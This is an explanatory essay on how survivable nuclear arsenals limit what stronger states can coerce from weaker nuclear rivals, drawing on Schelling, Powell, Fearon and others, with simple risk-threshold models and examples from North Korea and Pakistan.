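# Why nuclear deterrence limits what a stronger state can impose on a nuclear-armed rival

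## Deterrence, coercion and the ability to retaliate

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Strategists worked out most of the theory in the 1950s and 1960s with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. But the threat also works between very unequal states, so a poor country with outdated forces can keep a rich country with excellent ones from achieving some of its aims.

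North Korea is the extreme case. South Korea's central bank estimates the North's national income for 2025 at 48.5 trillion won, or about $34 billion, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). South Korea's own was 2,717 trillion won, roughly $1.9 trillion at the same exchange rate, and the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series gives $30.8 trillion for the United States. Together, the two allies' economies are about 970 times the size of North Korea's. The North Korean figure is uncertain because the country publishes no national accounts. NK Insider's *North Korea posts third straight year of 3% growth* (2026) explains that the bank applies South Korean prices to production data from South Korean agencies, so the result is not directly comparable with other countries' accounts. But even if North Korea's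 income were five times the bank's estimate, the ratio would still be close to two hundred to one.

Despite that margin, the allies have not been able to make Kim Jong Un, North Korea's ruler, give up his nuclear weapons. They cannot march on Pyongyang to remove him without putting their own cities at risk.

### Taking things and making people give them up

Much of the vocabulary for this puzzle comes from *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Schelling distinguished two uses of force that people often confuse, brute force and the power to hurt. Brute force takes or holds something by overpowering whoever is in the way, as when an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in early 1991 without needing Iraq's consent. Hurting someone, for example by burning a city, gains the attacker nothing directly.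 The power to hurt is useful only because the victim, or the next victim, will do something to avoid the pain, which is why Schelling described it as bargaining power.

Coercion means getting one's way by threats or limited harm. When the aim is to keep someone from acting, it is called deterrence. The small Western garrison in West Berlin could not have held off the Soviet army, but it served as a deterrent because an attack on it would have meant war with the United States. When the aim is to make someone do something, stop something or hand something over, it is called compellence, a word Schelling proposed, for want of a better one, in the book's second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*. He gives an example involving two allies. In June 1945, French troops occupied a corner of northern Italy that Charles de Gaulle meant to annex. President Truman told him that the French army would receive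 no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. The French depended completely on those supplies, and the threat worked.

Regime change, the removal of a state's rulers by an outside power, can be pursued by brute force or by threats. The United States used force in 2003, when it invaded Iraq and ended Saddam Hussein's government. Threats are poorly suited to this aim because, as Schelling pointed out, a threat works only if the victim believes he will be hurt if he refuses and spared if he complies. A ruler who expects prison or execution after losing power has little reason to comply.

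Even where the demand is milder, compelling is usually harder than deterring. Schelling explained this with cars. A driver who parks across a road has already made his threat, and the other driver decides whether they crash. Someone who wants the parked car to move has to drive at it fast enough that only the other man can prevent the collision, and has to convince him of that in time. A compelling state also needs to set a deadline, since otherwise its rival can keep putting off compliance. Its demand is harder to define, because "go back" leaves open how far, while "stay where you are" is clear. The rival may also fear that giving up one mile under threat will lead to a new threat for a second. A deterring state proves its good faith every day that it does not shoot, whereas a compelling state has to ask its rival to trust, before complying, that it will not demand more.

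This favours a weak state that mainly wants other countries to leave it alone. Its rivals want something changed, so they have the harder task. Schelling did not think the distinction between deterrence and compellence would always hold. He wrote that once fighting starts and territory is changing hands, the two sides' strategies may look much the same. But demanding that a government hand over weapons it already has is clearly compellence.

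### Why the stronger side used to win

One side's military strength offsets the other's, so a much larger army can eventually destroy a smaller one. But one country's ability to burn its enemy's cities does not reduce the enemy's ability to retaliate in kind, though it may make the enemy more reluctant to try. As Schelling noted, two sides cannot both overpower each other, but they can both hurt each other. A thousandfold advantage in wealth therefore buys a great deal of military strength, but a nuclear-armed rival can still retaliate.

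For most of history this made little practical difference, because an attacker usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could hurt the enemy's civilians. In the First World War, the Germans could not reach French civilians behind the front until they broke the Allied lines, and the Allies faced the same obstacle in reaching German civilians. An advance deep enough to do much damage to the population behind the front had usually also wrecked the defending army and more or less ended the war. Schelling called victory the "price of admission", and only the winner could dictate terms with the other side's towns and people at its mercy. The loser could do nothing comparable in return. Where the weaker side had no army worth fighting, the stronger could skip the battle, as the British did when they bombed the villages of Arab tribes in the 1920s and 1930s to make them submit.

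Before nuclear weapons, what one state could impose on another depended on which would win in battle, and that depended heavily on resources. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains that a state's security against invasion depended on the size and quality of its forces relative to its enemy's. Strong forces required a large population and an advanced economy, and alliances were the main way to make up a shortfall. Fearon argues that a state like North Korea would then have been basically helpless against a determined major power unless another major power supported it.

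There were partial exceptions, such as naval blockades, which could starve civilians whose army was still intact. Bombers could fly over the front, and in the 1920s and 1930s many people expected the next war to consist almost entirely of bombing. That did not happen, at least in Europe, because ordinary explosives could not do enough damage quickly enough. Germany's V-2 rocket reached London and no defence could stop it, but London carried on. "What the V-2 needed was a punitive payload worth carrying," Schelling wrote. Geography can also help a weak state. Seoul is so close to the border that, as Fearon notes, North Korea could do it terrible harm with conventional missiles alone. That qualifies the claim about helplessness and means that nuclear weapons are not the only thing protecting the Kim family, but a conventional threat to Seoul does not endanger American cities such as Los Angeles.

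### What nuclear weapons changed

Schelling thought the number of people nuclear weapons can kill was not the main thing that made them new. He remarked that, against people who cannot fight back, they can do little that could not be done with an ice pick. Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and the United States could have exterminated its population without nuclear weapons, through bombing, blockade and disease, if it had had the will and the time.

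He thought the difference lay partly in speed and above all in the order of events. A state that can deliver nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. It can do so at the start of a war or in the middle of one, even while losing. A state defeated in a conventional campaign, with its army in ruins and foreign tanks approaching the capital, can still inflict on the winner the kind of damage that only winners used to inflict. Winning the battle therefore no longer protects the winner's own population. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed only part of this. The two bombs were aimed at Japan's will and did little to its remaining military strength, but Japan had no means of retaliating in kind.

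The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons breaks the old link between wealth and security. A rich state can still build the better army and expect to win the battle, but it cannot reliably buy safety from the loser's retaliation. Fearon concludes that thousands of additional American warheads, tanks and soldiers do not make it any more possible to invade North Korea and depose the regime, provided that the North's nuclear weapons would survive long enough for it to use them.

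Deterrence depends on a nuclear force being able to survive an attack and retaliate, a condition Schelling himself attached to his argument. He observed that two gunfighters in a Western can each kill the other, but usually only the slower one dies. If a nuclear force is easy to destroy, its great power makes matters worse, because each side has a reason to strike first.

### Surviving the first blow

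The problem predates nuclear weapons. In 1941 the United States stationed B-17 bombers in the Philippines, hoping that the prospect of a counterattack would make Japan hesitate. The planes stood lined up on the ground and, according to a lecture from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), made such an attractive target that they invited the attack they were supposed to prevent.

To deter an attack, a state needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. The classic statement of this idea is *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1958 paper Albert Wohlstetter wrote at the research institute RAND. Wohlstetter was arguing against people who thought deterrence meant matching Soviet bombers and rockets one for one. Even a great many bombs might not deter, he wrote, because one obsolete aircraft with an old atomic bomb might destroy a whole field of modern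 jets and missiles. A commentary of the same title in Air & Space Forces Magazine put the point simply, saying that a state must plan around what it "would have left" after an attack, whatever it has now.

The force available for retaliation equals the number of warheads a state owns multiplied by the share that survives an attack. In a hypothetical case, one country keeps 300 warheads at two airfields and loses them all in a surprise attack on both. Another has 30 warheads on trucks scattered through mountains, and the same attack misses a fifth of them. The second country can still retaliate with six warheads, so a sensible enemy would leave it alone despite its smaller arsenal. Numbers do help when some share of the warheads survives, and the magazine concluded that American strength had to be "overwhelming". A very large arsenal is one way to have warheads left after an attack, but hiding,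 hardening or moving them is often cheaper and may be the only option for a small country.

The weapons are also useless if nobody can order their launch. In another RAND paper, *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter extended the requirement to what strategists now call nuclear command and control, the people, sensors and communications through which a state decides whether to use nuclear weapons and gives the order. These must also survive the attack the state is trying to deter.

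When two rivals can each ruin the other even after absorbing a first strike, they are in a state of mutual assured destruction, and striking first is suicidal. The United States and Russia have been in this position for decades, but the United States and North Korea are not, because the damage each could do to the other is nowhere near equal. A weaker nuclear state can still deter a stronger one without that symmetry. The stronger state only has to expect a loss greater than the prize is worth, and for a war it could choose not to fight, a real chance of losing a city or two may well be enough. Fearon puts the threshold at about that level, writing that a state able to destroy "some of an attacker's cities" is dangerous to invade. It is much less clear how small a chance would still deter.

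States have four main ways to ensure that their nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described them in an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

- **Submarines** are generally the hardest to find. The search area runs to tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. That leaves mostly sound, and engineers design the propellers, hulls and machinery to make very little of it. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes run into each other.
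- **Mobile launchers** are large trucks that carry missiles. They survive by moving often and by hiding in tunnels, under bridges or beneath camouflage netting.
- **Silos** do not hide at all. Satellites can photograph them, so they depend on thick concrete and steel, and on being numerous enough that an attacker must spend accurate warheads on every one.
- **Bombers** are very vulnerable on the runway, as the B-17s were. Crews can protect them by dispersing them, hiding them or keeping some in the air.

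Countries choose their nuclear delivery systems according to geography and politics. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China use road-mobile launchers. The United States has silos, submarines and bombers but no road-mobile launchers, which Winter-Levy says is because the public would not have accepted them on the highways. Having several systems makes retaliation harder to prevent, because a technique for finding submarines doesn't work against silos, and an attacker would have to defeat every system at once.

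### The limit, stated exactly

Nuclear weapons that can survive an attack limit what other states can impose on their owner. The limit depends mainly on what is at stake for the owner, and not much on how rich or well armed the other states are, because a threat to use nuclear weapons is believable only when the stakes are high enough. Winter-Levy gives territorial integrity and regime survival as examples of such stakes. He illustrates the limit with Russia. He puts the American economy at about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, but Russia's leaders can still respond to pressure on anything they care about enough by raising the risk of nuclear war.

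Under nuclear deterrence, states can still impose sanctions on a nuclear-armed rival, arm its enemies, spy on it and fight it over lesser stakes. Fearon states that major armed conflict can also happen between states with secure second-strike forces, and that the outcome would then depend less on relative strength than on which side was willing to run the greater risk of escalation. The Korean War of 1950–53, fought when both superpowers already had the bomb, gave an early indication of how such a war might go. Schelling called the fighting on the peninsula "all-out", and it killed tens of thousands of soldiers, but the United States used no nuclear weapons and kept its bombing campaign out of China.

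## How nuclear risk changes who wins a confrontation

If American and South Korean troops were advancing on Pyongyang, Kim Jong Un could launch a nuclear missile at Los Angeles. The United States would then destroy his government and very probably kill him. Launching would be close to suicide, and people tend not to believe suicidal threats. American leaders might therefore decide that Kim would rather gamble on surviving defeat, and might continue the advance.

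Strategists call this difficulty the credibility problem, and the political scientist Robert Powell spent much of his career building mathematical models of it. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) asked why two arsenals do not cancel out when each can make the losses from any war exceed the gains. If neither side can believably threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, the weapons should give neither any leverage, and the stronger army should win as it did before 1945.

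### Threats that leave something to chance

The standard answer comes from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) wrote that a threat generally has to take the form "I will". Someone who says "I may" admits that he has kept the choice open, and the other side will guess that he'll back out. But "I may" can work if the person making the threat does not fully control what happens. Kim's threat can work if others believe that a war in Korea might end in nuclear use despite both governments' efforts to avoid it, even if they doubt that he would calmly decide to die.

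Brinkmanship means competing by deliberately raising a shared risk of nuclear war until one side gives way. Schelling illustrates it with two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe him, but if he starts rocking the boat, it may capsize, so the other has a reason to row. In a purer version, a government owns a box with a roulette wheel that spins once a day and sets off total war if the wrong number comes up. The government starts the box and proves to its enemy that it cannot stop it until the enemy complies, so it can apply pressure without ever having to choose war.

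No government has such a box, but a crisis can create a similar danger. Schelling listed false alarms, mechanical failures, panic, madness, mischief and misread intentions as possible causes, and he expected the danger to rise with tension, when forces are on alert and each side knows the other may strike first. Fighting adds more ways to lose control. An air campaign against ordinary military targets may hit nuclear launchers or cut a leader off from his commanders, and he may be unable to tell whether the attacker meant to. A state with few launchers may scatter them and let local officers fire if they lose contact with headquarters, which makes retaliation more certain but also raises the risk of an unauthorised launch.

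On this view, a limited war is dangerous partly because it can grow into a total war. Schelling described the Western forces in Europe as a series of trip wires, each connected to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of an explosion rose as the Soviet army crossed more of them. He concluded that the side in danger of losing a limited war should not necessarily try to make it as safe as possible, and may do better to keep the risk of total war moderate but above zero. He was thinking of the West, which feared losing a conventional war in Europe, but a weak state facing the United States can use the same tactic.

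Schelling also explained why threatening a small chance of disaster can be better than threatening certain disaster. Suppose a state values successful deterrence at 1 and carrying out its threat at −200, and that misjudgement makes the threat fail one time in ten. Threatening certain disaster then has an expected value of 0.9 − 20, or −19.1. Threatening a one per cent chance of disaster has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7, so it is worth doing as long as one per cent is enough to deter. Like someone who survives one round of Russian roulette, a rival who defies such a threat and survives has learned little about how dangerous it is.

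There is some evidence that leaders have thought this way. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that leading officials in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis believed nuclear war could start without anyone deliberately choosing it. They accepted some risk of war and consciously used it to affect what the Soviets could do. Leaders don't have to be bold to act this way, because in Powell's account they hate raising the risk and continue only because they hate backing down more.

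Several specialists on command and control expect the risk of losing control to be higher in a new nuclear state than it was for the superpowers, while others expect it to be lower. Powell notes that even Kenneth Waltz, the best-known optimist, attributed deterrence to the possibility of nuclear use. The risk can be small, but deterrence of this kind would not work if it were zero.

### The highest risk each side will accept

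A simple model shows how small the risk can be. Let V be what the stronger state would gain by winning, C the cost of the conventional war, D the damage it would suffer in a nuclear attack, and p the probability that the war turns nuclear. Assume that it wins whenever the war stays conventional, and that doing nothing is worth zero. Attacking makes sense if

(1 − p)V − pD − C > 0,

which is the same as

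p < (V − C) / (V + D).

With V = 10, C = 2 and D = 1,000, the limit is 8 divided by 1,010, which is about 0.8%, or 1 in 126. If the chance of a nuclear attack is higher than that, the war is not worth fighting, even though without nuclear weapons the stronger state would be certain to win and would gain much more than it lost.

The weaker ruler weighs what he would lose by yielding, L, against what he would lose in a nuclear war, D′. Leaving aside losses from conventional fighting, he resists as long as the risk of nuclear war, p, is below L/D′. If the demand is for a disputed islet that he values at 5, and his loss in a nuclear war would be 1,000, he yields once the risk passes 0.5%. But if yielding means trial and execution, L is almost as large as D′ and the ratio approaches 1. A ruler who puts the two losses at 950 and 1,000 will resist up to a risk of 95%. Each side's losses are measured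 on its own scale, so there is no need to compare Kim's losses with America's.

The highest risk a side will accept is its resolve. Here is how the stronger state's resolve changes with the inputs:

| Case | V | C | D | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Conventional war costs nothing | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Prize 5 times as valuable | 50 | 2 | 1,000 | 4.6% |
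| Prize 50 times as valuable | 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 33% |
| Nuclear damage halved | 10 | 2 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Nuclear damage cut by 90% | 10 | 2 | 100 | 7.3% |
| Nuclear damage cut by 99% | 10 | 2 | 10 | 40% |

The stronger state already wins by assumption, so conventional superiority affects the calculation mainly through C. Even an army that could conquer the enemy without losses would raise the limit only from 0.8% to 1.0%. Spending on better tanks and aircraft therefore gives the state very little extra freedom to attack, however much it improves the chances in battle.

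The prize, V, and the nuclear damage, D, matter far more. To indicate the size of D, Powell cites a calculation by the physicist and policy scholar Steve Fetter that a 20-kiloton weapon used on a sparsely populated city without civil defence would kill 40,000 people and injure 40,000 more. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, thought that a decision leading to even one bomb on one city would be a "catastrophic blunder". Fetter and Charles Glaser judged that American interests in regional disputes are generally not truly vital. On those views, V is a small fraction of D.

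That can change if doing nothing would also bring a large loss. In Powell's formula, a state's resolve is the highest risk of nuclear disaster it will accept, (w + s)/(w + d), where w is the payoff from prevailing, s is the loss from submitting and d is the loss from a nuclear disaster. If the United States came to believe that a rival would probably attack it sooner or later, and put the loss from leaving that rival alone at 200, its resolve would jump to about 21% with w = 10 and d = 1,000. As s approaches d, resolve approaches 100% for either side. The ruler who expects to hang is in this position, but a strong state that thinks it is about to be attacked anyway could be too.

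The model treats p as a known number, but both sides influence it and neither can measure it. It also ignores how risk builds up over time. If a war carries a 0.1% risk of nuclear use each week, the stronger state in the starting case reaches its limit in about eight weeks. At 1% a week, it reaches it in less than six days. Finally, the model assumes that a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a city is one-thousandth as bad as losing it, and real leaders may not see it that way.

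It also treats a government as one person. Officers who expect to outlive the regime have much less to lose by surrendering than the ruler does, and he needs them to carry out his orders, which could make nuclear use less likely. But a ruler about to lose everything has little reason to hold back, so p could rise steeply as the invaders near the capital, and nuclear use at that point might well be deliberate.

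### From a wrestling match to an auction

Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which the stronger party may throw the other even if it cares less about the result. He says conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction. The two states bid with nuclear risk or limited nuclear use, and the side losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid.

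Powell formally modeled brinkmanship as an auction. Both sides run the risk of disaster, and the side that quits first determines how much, whereas in an ordinary auction only the winner pays. If one government would accept a risk of up to 5% and the other stops at 2%, the crisis ends at 2% and both have run that risk. Economists call this an all-pay, second-price auction.

A state that bids and loses is worse off than if it hadn't bid, so a state that knows it will be outlasted shouldn't bid. Powell's model therefore has no crises when both sides know which of them is more resolute. He applies this to small nuclear states, arguing that it will usually be clear that a regime would run more risk to survive than the United States would run to depose it, so the United States will generally not try.

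Crises happen when each government thinks it might be the more determined one. In Powell's main numerical example, each side sees an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%, because holding out longer improves its chances without guaranteeing victory. Powell presents these figures only as suggestive. He also finds that the danger is greatest when the smaller state's apparent resolve is intermediate, because both sides may then push on. A smaller state that is probably irresolute backs down early, and the United States stays away from one that is obviously very resolute. In the model, a state does better if others consider it unusually willing to take risks, which gives any small nuclear state a reason to cultivate that reputation.

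Powell's earlier work shows that the more determined side doesn't always win. Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, used game theory to formalise the ideas of resolve and critical risk. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, analysed a crisis as a sequence of moves by two states, each unsure of the other's resolve. In this model, correcting misperceptions can make a crisis less stable, greater resolve can lower a state's chance of prevailing, and the more resolute state may lose. One possible explanation for that loss is that the risk a state will accept depends on its beliefs about its rival as well as on its own stakes, so a determined government may back down first if it believes its opponent is a fanatic.

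The same paper found that crises over severe conflicts of interest are less likely than crises over milder ones, which fits the rarity of attempts to overthrow nuclear-armed governments. Powell's 1990 book, *Nuclear Deterrence Theory: The Search for Credibility*, presented these models alongside another approach to the credibility problem, in which a state destroys one or a few targets and threatens to destroy the rest.

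### Missile defence and the price of using more force

Powell wrote the 2003 paper just after President George W. Bush ordered the deployment of a national missile defence. Its supporters hoped it would restore America's freedom to act against small nuclear states. In the model, a defence with effectiveness e reduces the nuclear damage from D to (1 − e)D, so the bottom rows of the table above also show the effect of missile defence. A system that halves the expected damage raises the starting limit from 0.8% to 1.6%. At 95% effectiveness, the design requirement Powell quotes for a small attack, the limit is about 13%, so most of the benefit comes when the defence is close to perfect.

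Powell reaches a similar conclusion with the full model. He also finds that a better defence makes the United States more willing to intervene and to hold on, which raises the risk of a crisis getting out of control. For most levels of effectiveness, the chance that a nuclear weapon lands on the United States also rises, even if no one overestimates the defence. The United States gets its way more often and is better off on average, despite the greater chance of losing a city. Against a very resolute opponent, the defence has to be nearly flawless before the danger falls again.

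Military strength plays almost no part in these models. Powell came to think this was artificial, because leaders in some real crises seem to have faced a trade-off between power and risk. In Powell's (2015) *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, the challenger decides how much force to use. More force strengthens its military position but also makes nuclear war more likely. The more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side, the less force the challenger uses. So a state with an enormous conventional advantage may use only a small part of it, launching a few air strikes, for example, when it could send half a million troops.

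Powell's 2015 model also formalizes what strategists call the stability-instability paradox. When extra force raises the nuclear risk steeply, high-level violence becomes less likely and low-level violence becomes more likely. A weak state may want to make the risk rise more steeply, for instance by keeping nuclear weapons close to the front, where an invasion would quickly endanger them. This would help against an invasion but do little against raids.

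More recent work also accounts for conventional forces. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, in *International Organization*, models states that may fight a conventional war over an asset, knowing that the war could escalate by accident. *Threading the Needle* (2025) gives two conditions under which conventional success can still coerce a nuclear-armed rival. The challenger needs a military option that succeeds without crossing certain escalation thresholds, and it needs a strong nuclear retaliatory force of its own. The United States has such a force and might find a limited option for seizing an island or destroying an airbase. It is hard to imagine one for removing a government, because that aim itself crosses the threshold the rival cares about most.

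### Whether the larger arsenal has the advantage

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig accepts that nuclear crises are contests of risk but maintains that the size of the arsenals matters. In a 2013 article, *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, he argued that superiority raises a state's resolve, because a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war will run a greater risk of one. He supported this with statistics on past crises, which other scholars dispute.

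The argument is sound in theory, and the threshold model shows where it matters. Kroenig's superior state has a smaller D because it expects less damage from a nuclear war. Suppose the weaker ruler values some disputed right at 10 and the damage from nuclear war at 1,000, so that he will accept a 1% risk of war. The stronger state will accept only 0.8%, so it gives way first. If superiority halves the damage it expects, its limit rises to 1.6% and the ruler gives way first. So a larger arsenal could decide disputes over modest stakes. It can't decide a dispute in which the ruler will accept a 95% risk, unless it reduces the stronger state's expected damage to almost nothing, which would take something close to a disarming first strike.

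Robert Jervis, another political scientist, made the opposing case in his 1979 article *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter*. Once each side can do unbearable damage to the other, he argued, the ability to do more adds little. A president who expects to lose ten cities will hardly feel bold because the enemy would lose fifty. Jervis thought that planners who counted warheads were treating nuclear weapons like conventional ones, where relative advantage is what matters. In the model's terms, he claimed that D remains so large compared with V that halving it makes no practical difference. That is convincing for the Cold War superpowers, but less obviously right for the United States and a state with a few dozen warheads, where D could plausibly be anything from catastrophic to zero.

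Keir Lieber and Daryl Press went further in their 2020 book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*. They argued that great powers should have relaxed if a secure ability to retaliate had made them safe. Instead, those powers kept building weapons, looking for ways to destroy each other's forces, and competing for allies and territory. Lieber and Press think the powers had good reasons, because an arsenal that can survive an attack is hard to build and a rival may later find a way to destroy it. Jervis had long accepted that governments often behaved as if nuclear weapons had changed little, but he mostly blamed this on leaders misunderstanding their situation.

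That reply treats behaviour that contradicts the theory as a mistake by the leaders, which makes it difficult to say what would count against the theory. Lieber and Press better explain why governments keep spending on nuclear forces, but their argument is mainly about whether an arsenal would survive an attack. It gives a stronger state reason to hope that it might one day disarm a weaker one, and the weaker state reason to worry. But invading remains dangerous while the weaker state can still fire some of its weapons.

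Another criticism is that brinkmanship describes only some crises. Bell and Macdonald (2019) sort nuclear crises into four types, based on how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. Brinkmanship in Schelling's sense fits best where neither side wants to go first but control is poor. In their "firestorm" type, control is poor and the temptation to strike first is also strong. A small arsenal that might not survive an attack creates that temptation, so the risk would be higher than accidents alone would make it. An invader then has even more reason to stay out, but a crisis that neither side wanted is also more likely to end in nuclear use.

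### Judging resolve before a crisis

The most serious weakness of all these models is that nobody can observe resolve in advance. Every government gains by appearing determined, so its statements are weak evidence of its resolve. If analysts instead infer resolve from the outcome, by assuming that the winner cared more, the models can explain any result and so cannot predict one.

Differences between leaders make this harder still. The political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue that leaders differ in their tolerance for risk, emotional self-control and resilience, and that one leader can never be sure what another is thinking or feeling. Even someone who knew exactly what a government stood to lose could not predict how a frightened, exhausted leader would act. The calm second half of the Cold War is not much of a guide either. Powell cites Richard Betts's point that the superpowers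 had first worked out each other's limits through dangerous crises over Berlin and Cuba. The United States and a new nuclear state may have to do the same.

This uncertainty matters least in regime change, because an outsider can see roughly what is at stake for a ruler who will lose his power and perhaps his life. In the starting example, the stronger state accepts a risk of 0.8% and the ruler accepts 95%. Even if the first figure were ten times too low and the second ten times too high, the ruler would still accept more risk than the stronger state. An offer of safe exile might greatly reduce the risk he would accept, if he believed the offer.

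For lesser demands, the two limits may both be near 1%, and no one could say beforehand which is higher. The weaker state can't count on winning those disputes, especially if it is the one demanding a change. A ruler who will risk everything to stay in power probably won't do so to gain a fishing ground, and his neighbours know that. In *Standoffs*, a chapter on crisis bargaining, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for coercion and have limited use for conquest.

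## What nuclear weapons protect and what they leave open to pressure

How well nuclear weapons protect a ruler depends on what his rival demands. The table ranks five demands by how much each threatens the ruler and gives the threshold model's limit for the weaker side, L/D′, for each. The figures for L, his loss from yielding, are invented, and D′, his loss in a nuclear war, is 1,000 throughout.

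| Demand | What the ruler would lose | L | Highest risk he will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion or regime change | Power, freedom and probably his life | 950 | 95% |
| Core territory | A major province, and perhaps his hold on power | 400 | 40% |
| Disarmament | His protection against the first two demands | 50–500 | 5–50% |
| Policy concessions | Control over, say, trade rules or political prisoners | 20 | 2% |
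| Conduct abroad | The benefits of, say, arms sales or raids on a neighbour | 5 | 0.5% |

The stronger state in the earlier example would accept a risk of 0.8%, so it could outlast this ruler only on the last demand. But the stronger state's stake also varies. Americans might care little about who governs a distant country but a great deal if that country's agents bomb their airliners. A prize five times as valuable raised the stronger state's limit to 4.6%, which would be enough to win policy concessions too. Nuclear weapons protect the ruler less against demands further down the list because he has less to lose by yielding, and sometimes also because his rival has more to gain by insisting.

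Pakistan once gave a rough public version of such a ranking. In January 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who oversaw its nuclear weapons, told visiting Italian physicists that Pakistan might use them if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, strangled its economy, or caused political destabilisation or large-scale subversion (Yusuf and Zeb 2026, in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*). Moeed Yusuf, a former Pakistani national security adviser, and his co-author think Kidwai named such extreme conditions partly to calm foreign fears of early nuclear use.

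A raid on a militant camp meets none of those conditions. But the conditions concern India's methods as well as its aims, so a blockade in support of a modest demand might meet the third, which concerns Pakistan's economy. Pakistan cited that condition when an Indian minister suggested scrapping the treaty that guarantees most of Pakistan's river water. Nobody has said how much territory counts as "a large part".

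### Why regime change is the hardest demand

A ruler facing overthrow has almost nothing left to lose, and he can lose the ability to use his nuclear weapons if he waits. Suppose he has 30 launchers and an invader's aircraft destroy 15% of the remaining ones each day. He has about 13 after five days and six after ten. If he means to stop the invasion with nuclear weapons, he has to use them while he still has enough left to threaten something worse. He might fire one weapon at a port full of arriving troops and keep the rest aimed at cities. The invader can't remove this pressure by fighting well, because faster progress gives the ruler less time to wait.

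Lauren Sukin, a political scientist writing for the United States Institute of Peace in 2024, argues that great superiority can strengthen a weaker state's resolve. The United States can threaten North Korea's existence, which two equal powers cannot easily do to each other, so North Korean leaders treat nearly every crisis as a matter of survival. Sukin and Abby Fanlo studied 24 nuclear crises and found that states far more powerful than their opponents were unlikely to achieve their goals. The sample is small, and the pattern could also arise because very strong states make harder demands.

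A ruler has reason to doubt a stronger state's promise to leave him alone if he gives up his weapons, even though both sides would be better off with that deal than in a war. Once he has disarmed, he can no longer punish the other side for breaking its promise, and even a president who intends to keep it cannot bind the next one. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Sukin notes that the United States pursued regime change in Libya after that country's disarmament deal.

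The commitment problem explains the wide range for disarmament in the table. If the ruler thinks there is a 10% chance of overthrow after he disarms, his expected loss is a tenth of 950, and he will accept a nuclear risk of up to 9.5% to keep his weapons. If he thinks the chance is 50%, he will accept a risk of up to 47.5%. Distrust can therefore make a demand for disarmament almost as threatening as a demand for surrender, even when the stronger state wants only the weapons.

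A ruler can accept limits on an arsenal more easily than disarmament, because a state that agrees to stop at 50 warheads still has 50 to retaliate with if betrayed. The Quincy Institute's *From Punishment to Denial* recommends offering North Korea sanctions relief in return for such limits and dropping immediate disarmament as a goal. The stronger state would still be unable to invade under a cap, so it would have to give up its main aim.

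### When a limited strike looks like an overthrow

A stronger state may intend a strike only as punishment, but its rival has to guess whether a larger attack will follow. The Quincy Institute paper describes how this could lead to nuclear use in Korea. South Korea has plans to destroy the North's launchers pre-emptively and kill its leader, and Pyongyang could mistake a "measured" strike on one military installation for the start of that campaign. It might then fire a small nuclear weapon at a military target in the South to make the allies stop.

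The choice of targets affects how likely a ruler is to mistake a limited punishment for the start of an overthrow. Suppose he initially thinks that one attack in 20 is the start of an overthrow. Suppose also that an overthrow would almost certainly open with strikes on radars, airfields and command posts, and that one limited punishment in five would too. If the first bombs hit those targets, he should raise his estimate from 5% to about 21%. Now suppose that half of limited punishments open with a strike on an empty training camp, but only a tenth of overthrows do. If the first bombs hit a camp, his estimate should drop to about 1%. But it is hard for the attacker to spare radars and airfields, because the defender uses them to shoot back and the attacker's pilots want them destroyed most.

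Pakistan's leaders had to make such a guess on the night of 26 February 2019, when Indian aircraft bombed a site near the town of Balakot. According to Yusuf and Zeb, Pakistan believed the aircraft could carry nuclear weapons, and its leaders had to wait for daylight to find out what the bombs had hit. Yusuf and Zeb think the leaders could have taken the raid for an attempted pre-emptive strike. Pakistan waited and responded the next day with conventional weapons only.

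### Arranging a small arsenal against a larger army

A weak state can use these dangers to its advantage. The political scientist Vipin Narang described how in *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), which sorts the nuclear forces of France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa into three postures. A state with a *catalytic* posture threatens to bring out its weapons so that a powerful friend, usually the United States, will step in. A state with an *assured retaliation* posture keeps weapons that can retaliate against a nuclear attack. A state with an *asymmetric escalation* posture threatens to use nuclear weapons first, and early, against a conventional attack.

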